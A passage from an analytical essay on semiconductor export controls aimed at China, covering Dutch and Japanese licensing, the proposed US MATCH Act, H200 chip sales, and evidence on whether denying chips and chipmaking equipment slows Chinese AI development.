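ASML needs a Dutch licence to export either of the two listed types of machine. The Dutch government decides case by case, using criteria from December 2022. It considers whether the export could contribute to military or other undesirable uses, create unwanted dependencies, or weaken Dutch technological leadership and Western standards. The last two criteria go well beyond preventing the spread of weapons and bring the Dutch reasoning close to the American.

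If the Chinese factory makes advanced chips, the American limits on staff and spare parts also apply, whichever company sold the machine.

All three governments can stop the original sale of a listed machine, but their powers differ much more once it has left the country. A shared list would not remove that difference. CSIS points out that Japan would have to amend its law to restrict its citizens abroad, because METI cannot do so by ordinance.

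### From exemption to ultimatum

In December 2024 Washington gave allies a reason to close such gaps themselves. BIS extended its jurisdiction over foreign chipmaking equipment, but exempted exports from countries with equivalent controls, including Japan and the Netherlands. A Japanese toolmaker shipping from Japan could therefore deal with METI alone, while a company shipping a comparable machine from South Korea, which had no exemption, could need an American licence. The exemption gave governments some control over their own exports if they kept their rules close to the American ones.

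The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, as introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would replace that bargain with a 150-day deadline. The office of Senator Ricketts (2026), a sponsor, said the bill would cover every facility run by five Chinese companies, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, and cut off foreign exports and servicing to them.

The House version allows more time. Under the US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), American agencies would have 90 days to identify the equipment that China cannot match and the factories that matter most. They would meanwhile ask allied governments to do three things:

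- control that equipment for the whole of China;
- presume denial for anything going to the listed factories;
- require licences for servicing machines there.

Controls with "the same practical effect" would also count. If any allied supplier country had not complied after 240 days, the Commerce Department would have to impose American controls on its equipment. The deadline could be extended once, by 60 days.

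The department could do this by withdrawing exemptions or restricting components. The bill would cover foreign products that have any controlled American content or contain chips presumed to come from American technology, so toolmakers would gain little by removing a few American parts. Washington could lift its controls once an ally complied, but would have to restore them if the ally relaxed its policy. The bill also forbids any extension that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied competitors, a clause that will not ease allies' suspicions about American commercial motives.

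The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the MATCH Act on 22 April by 36 votes to 8, according to the vote tracker wtfvote.us (*MATCH Act*). By late November the bill had become part of the negotiations over the annual US defence bill. *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quotes Dutch trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma telling parliament that this had made adoption much more likely. He wanted the MATCH Act taken out.

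The Dutch foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). In early December the Dutch parliament wrote to American lawmakers, warning that the MATCH Act could undermine the technological advantage it was meant to protect (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*). Prime Minister Rob Jetten then announced his own appeal to Congress. The bill had not become law by 5 December.

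The Dutch are still willing to work with Washington on chips, but they object to Washington deciding Dutch export policy. In June they joined Pax Silica, a US-led chip alliance (Martindale, 2026, *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win*).

### Tariffs and trust

Suzuki's proposal also depends on how Washington treats its partners on other issues. In April 2024 Schneider asked him whether a second Trump administration would damage Japan and whether the region still needed American involvement, and he answered yes to both. He had also pointed out that an American president can raise tariffs by declaring a product a matter of national security, as Trump did with steel, and that Japan has no such power. He said the 25 per cent steel tariff made it uncompetitive to produce steel in Japan for the American market.

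He did not explain how a group of 10 to 15 countries would hold together if its largest member put tariffs on the rest. The broad markets he proposes with Bromley and Freymann would give partners something in return for lost Chinese sales, but tariffs would reduce that benefit. A government can more easily justify giving up business in China if its companies expect to sell more in the United States.

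### What would count in Suzuki's favour

So far, American pressure has the better record, at least for getting controls started. The Dutch acted on EUV in 2019 and on DUV in 2023 after American lobbying, and Japan's 2023 ordinance and 2025 extension also followed American requests. The case for a small group would be stronger if its members adopted a significant control before Washington demanded it, or kept one after Washington relaxed its own.

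Licensing records would help too. If METI and the Dutch government published licence refusals by type of machine, outsiders could see whether a Chinese factory that was denied a machine in one country bought it in another. Sales figures could show this less directly, though stockpiling would distort them for a year or more.

Servicing may provide an earlier test. If Congress drops the MATCH Act but Tokyo and The Hague still agree on common limits for repairing machines in China, Suzuki will have a much stronger case. If the two governments wait for the next American deadline, the small group will look more like a way of carrying out American policy than an alternative to it.

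## Can denial hold back China's AI?

Even if suppliers agreed on controls for every machine, they would achieve little if China could soon make good chips without their machines. Suzuki's firmest claim about this, in his essay for Allen's CSIS collection, is that if China can buy advanced chipmaking machines and improves its design skills, it will be able to make advanced chips even if the United States stops supplying designs and software. On this view, a ban on selling finished chips works only while China cannot get the machines to make its own.

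Suzuki is more guarded about results. His essay mentions a perception in Japan that pressure through export controls would probably have limited effect and might strengthen other countries' chip industries relative to Japan's, but he does not say whether he shares it. Neither the essay nor his 2024 interview with Schneider estimates how long the controls have set back China's AI developers. Both predate the success of the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek and Washington's decision to allow sales of the H200 chip to China.

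### The South Korean precedent

Japan had its own reason to doubt that such pressure works. In 2019 it restricted exports to South Korea during a dispute over Koreans forced to work for Japanese companies in the Second World War. Suzuki writes that the restrictions were meant as punishment, although Tokyo officially blamed weaknesses in South Korea's export controls. South Korea strengthened those controls, but Japan kept the restrictions until relations improved under President Yoon Suk Yeol. Japanese exports fell, while South Korea built up its own production.

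Suzuki gives no production figures, so it is hard to tell how much of the new capacity South Korean companies would have built anyway. His account is plausible, because Samsung and SK Hynix are huge customers and had an urgent reason to find other suppliers. But learning to purify hydrogen fluoride, one of the restricted materials, is far easier than learning to build an EUV machine, so the precedent is a better guide to materials and simpler tools than to EUV. It should still worry Japan, because 19 of its 23 controlled items are for steps other than lithography, where more companies compete and a newcomer has an easier start.

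### Japan's sales to China after the controls

*The Trade Effects of Export Control Regulations in Japan*, by Hayakawa, Kimura and Yamanouchi, examines whether Japan's 2023 controls reduced trade, using monthly data on exports to 151 countries from January 2021 to December 2023. It compares chipmaking equipment with 27 similar kinds of machinery outside the controls, and China with the 42 countries for which exporters can use a general licence. The model also accounts for each country's changing demand, each product's worldwide trend and the American rules of October 2022.

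Exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose after the controls took effect, to about 1.75 times what the comparison would predict (the model is exponential, with a coefficient of 0.562, and e^0.562 is about 1.75). In two other versions of the model, the increase was about 70 and 78 per cent. Exports had already started to rise between the announcement and the start of the controls.

Japanese statistics do not show whether China bought more of the controlled machines, because they put all chipmaking equipment, including the 22 restricted items, under a single code. The data also cover only five months of the controls, when Chinese factories were stockpiling. Exports to Taiwan, one of the comparison countries, were falling, which makes the increase in exports to China look larger.

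Chinese import statistics are more useful because they divide the equipment into ten categories. Imports of physical vapour deposition machines from Japan fell to about 65 per cent below the expected level. Imports of step-and-repeat aligners, a class of lithography machine, rose to about five times the expected level. Hayakawa and colleagues suggest that these may have been older models outside the controls, which Chinese factories can use to make power chips for electric cars.

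So the controls may have blocked some machines while sales of others boomed. This is roughly what a narrow control should do, but it adds to another of Suzuki's worries. He told Schneider that China can make legacy chips in massive amounts and more cheaply than anyone else. He fears it will dominate that market and destroy producers elsewhere, including Japan's Renesas.

He offered no figures on prices or market shares, but the controls could plausibly make this outcome more likely. A Chinese chipmaker that cannot move to more advanced nodes can still invest in older ones, and Japanese toolmakers are free to sell it the machines. Some of Tokyo Electron's gains in China may therefore come at Renesas's expense. Export controls are a poor remedy because the military case for them is much weaker for car chips. Tariffs would work better, but Washington has postponed its additional tariffs on Chinese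 legacy chips until June 2027.

### DeepSeek and the case for scarcity

In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that it had trained a model comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4 for just $5.6 million. A month later it released R1, a cheap model that reasons through problems step by step. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI, because engineers short of computing power were finding ways to use it more efficiently.

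RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary first published in The Wire China, took the opposite view, arguing that DeepSeek had exploited gaps in the controls, including smuggling and the sale of chips that matched American performance despite the 2022 rules. Makoto Shiono, a colleague of Suzuki's, writes in the Institute of Geoeconomics' *A ‘Sputnik’ moment in the global AI race* that DeepSeek largely used Nvidia's H800. Nvidia could sell that chip to China until the October 2023 update, so DeepSeek's success is weak evidence about what an effective ban would do.

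Despite this objection, scarcity may still explain why DeepSeek looked for more efficient methods, but that does not show that the controls accelerated Chinese AI. They did so only if DeepSeek would have done worse with more chips, which is hard to believe. American developers can also adopt efficient methods once they are public, and they have more chips to use them on.

Shiono concludes instead that talented people are the real driver of success in AI. Many of DeepSeek's staff graduated from leading Chinese universities, and very few had studied in Europe or the United States. A comparison of national AI strategies by the Institute of Geoeconomics (2025) similarly finds that China is still behind in advanced chips but increasingly able to produce competitive researchers at home. Export controls on chips and machines do not affect China's ability to train these researchers.

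### Selling the H200

After the 2023 update ruled out the H800, Nvidia offered China a weaker chip, the H20. Washington began requiring licences for it in April 2025 and then agreed to grant some. In August, Beijing told Chinese technology companies to stop buying it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang unsure if China would buy its H200 chips*, Beijing was responding to comments by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, about Chinese "addiction" to American technology. Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to practically nothing.

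President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the much faster H200 if it paid the US government 25 per cent of the proceeds, as Caixin's *Nvidia Welcomes U.S. Nod to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) reported. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) puts the H200 at 13 times the speed of the H20, but it assumes a shortcut for calculations that contain many zeros only for the H200. Without the shortcut, the H200 is still a little under seven times as fast.

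BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) put the decision into practice in January by moving applications for the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review. Baker McKenzie's *米国商務省産業安全保障局（BIS）、米国から中国及びマカオ向けに輸出されるAI半導体関連製品に関する輸出許可審査方針を改定* (2026) ("BIS revises its licensing policy for AI chip products exported from the US to China and Macau") lists the conditions. Exporters must have an independent US laboratory test the chips, check who the buyers are, guard against remote access by others and certify that American customers have enough supply. Re-exports from other countries still face a presumption of denial.

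ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) defends the sales, arguing that the ban had given Beijing what it wanted, a protected market for Chinese chipmakers. It adds that the H200 uses a 2022 design that Nvidia has since replaced. Officials judged that Huawei already offered comparable systems, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Outlook Business' *Trump Greenlights Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China to Counter Huawei*.

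Eiki Tagami, who wrote the Institute of Geoeconomics' 2026 article on chokepoints, thinks Chinese chips still lag behind the H200. The two judgments are compatible, since Huawei can make up for weaker chips by linking more of them together, though this uses more electricity and more scarce factory output.

By Tagami's figures, the United States could sell China the H200 and still keep its lead. He reports that Nvidia's B300 is more than twice as fast as an H200, and that the next generation, Rubin, could be 3.5 to 5 times as fast as a B300. A Rubin chip could therefore be at least 7 to 10 times as fast as an H200. A Chinese company that replaced its H20s with H200s would have chips nearly seven times as fast, but if its American rival moved from H200s to Rubin at the same time, the Chinese company would be at least as far behind as before.

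These ratios are approximate, because a chip's speed depends on the precision of the numbers it works with. They also compare single chips, so a Chinese company could close the gap by buying seven to ten H200s for every Rubin chip its rival bought, if Washington licensed that many and the company could power them. The number of chips licensed therefore matters as much as the model.

So far the number has been small, because of restrictions by both Washington and Beijing. Tagami writes that Beijing has reportedly limited H200s to applications under government control. In May, Caixin's *Nvidia Still Not Sure It Can Sell H200 Chips in China* (2026) reported that the company was still unsure whether sales would go ahead. By September, according to CSIS's *Export Controls*, Nvidia had licences for limited quantities but expected no meaningful shipments soon, because both governments were restricting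 them.

CSIS also argues that the controls have accelerated China's efforts to become self-sufficient in chips. Suzuki describes the same mechanism in South Korea, but China's case is less clear. Beijing had identified its reliance on imported chips as a weakness in 2015, seven years before the October controls. When Washington offered the H200, Beijing restricted its use, so renewed American sales would probably not persuade it to stop supporting Chinese chipmakers. The controls probably had more effect on Chinese companies, which had been content to buy from Nvidia and now had a reason to help a domestic supplier improve.

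### China's own chips

Denial has slowed Chinese companies before. Wonho Yeon writes in Allen's collection that Huawei had the largest share of the world smartphone market in 2020, then almost entirely left the business after Washington cut it off from advanced chips. The ban set it back about three years, until a Chinese-made 7-nanometre chip allowed it to return with a new phone in 2023.

That manufacturing ability predates the October controls. The research firm TechInsights reported in July 2022 that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had produced 7-nanometre chips with DUV machines. Tagami writes that China had reportedly reached mass production by 2023, and that a prototype Chinese EUV machine was reported in December 2025. A prototype is far from a machine that can run continuously in a factory, but if Chinese companies can turn it into one, the controls will lose their most important chokepoint.

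Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, estimates what this would mean for AI. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad. In its looser scenario, Chinese companies can rent American chips through large US cloud companies. In its stricter scenario, the United States ends H200 licences and enforces controls on smuggling and remote access, which would double the American advantage in 2027 from 6 times to 12. The projections for 2030 depend heavily on Chinese factories.

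| US policy | American advantage in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter | 17 times | 5 times |

A strict policy combined with fast Chinese growth leaves the United States no further ahead than a loose policy with slow growth. If these projections are even roughly right, Suzuki has good reason to prioritize controls on equipment, because controls on chip sales will matter much less by the end of the decade if China can make enough chips itself. The projections also suggest that chip controls can still make a large difference until then.

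Washington has recently moved towards the stricter policy. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers Chinese companies that use American chips in other countries' data centres, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that these companies had been training AI models there. Suzuki's warning about the weakest link concerned a machine that crossed a border, but companies that rent computing power can use chips without bringing them into China.

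박 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* ("US takes aim at South-East Asian data centres to block China's indirect use of AI chips") that an overseas data centre needs a licence for advanced chips if the combined processing performance it provides to companies with Chinese parents exceeds 12 million. An H200 scores about 15,800 on this measure, so the limit equals about 760 of these chips. Computing power that reaches a Chinese company through an intermediary counts towards the limit, but there is an exception for some commercial recommendation systems.

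The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers an "unacceptable risk of diversion", according to ChinaTechNews' *US moves to block China’s remote access to AI chips* (2026). American-owned companies there can avoid the new requirement if they report to BIS. Another part of the rule tightens checks on foreign factories that make and package advanced chips, so that Chinese designers cannot use them to get around the controls.

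### What a three-month lag measures

None of this has left Chinese models far behind. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculates from benchmark scores that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in early December. In cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI put the gap between open-weight and closed models at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). A three-month lead falls well short of what Sullivan wanted, which was "as large of a lead as possible."

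But we can't infer what the controls achieved from the lag, because nobody knows how large it would have been without them. Chinese developers might have drawn level, or might still have been about three months behind. They have also had access to a changing mix of chips that they bought legally, smuggled, rented abroad or obtained from Huawei. A strong Chinese model could mean that developers need fewer chips than Washington assumed, or that they had more than the rules were meant to allow.

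Benchmarks also measure a model's quality, but a shortage of computing power may show up elsewhere. A developer with few chips can concentrate them on one excellent model and then be unable to serve many customers or try many new ideas. It can also learn from its American rivals' published methods and outputs, which keeps it close behind them but doesn't enable it to lead.

Public models also provide little evidence about military power, which Suzuki gives as the purpose of the controls. Measuring the controls' military effect would require knowing how much computing power the Chinese military uses and what it has had to give up, and China does not publish this information.

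Better evidence can be obtained for commercial AI. Analysts would need estimates of how many advanced chips each major Chinese developer controls or rents, where the chips came from, and how much computing power went into each model. They would also need output and defect rates from Chinese chip factories to judge how quickly domestic chips are replacing foreign ones. Hayakawa and colleagues ask governments to disclose more about how they apply their controls and to use narrower categories in trade statistics, which would at least show whether the restricted machines are still reaching China.

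The November rule may provide a more direct test. Some Chinese developers relied heavily on rented chips in South-East Asia, while others had most of their chips at home. If BIS enforces the rule and the first group falls behind the second over the next year, the gap would roughly measure how much denial slows a developer. If the two groups progress at the same rate, either computing power matters less than Washington believes or the first group has found another supplier.
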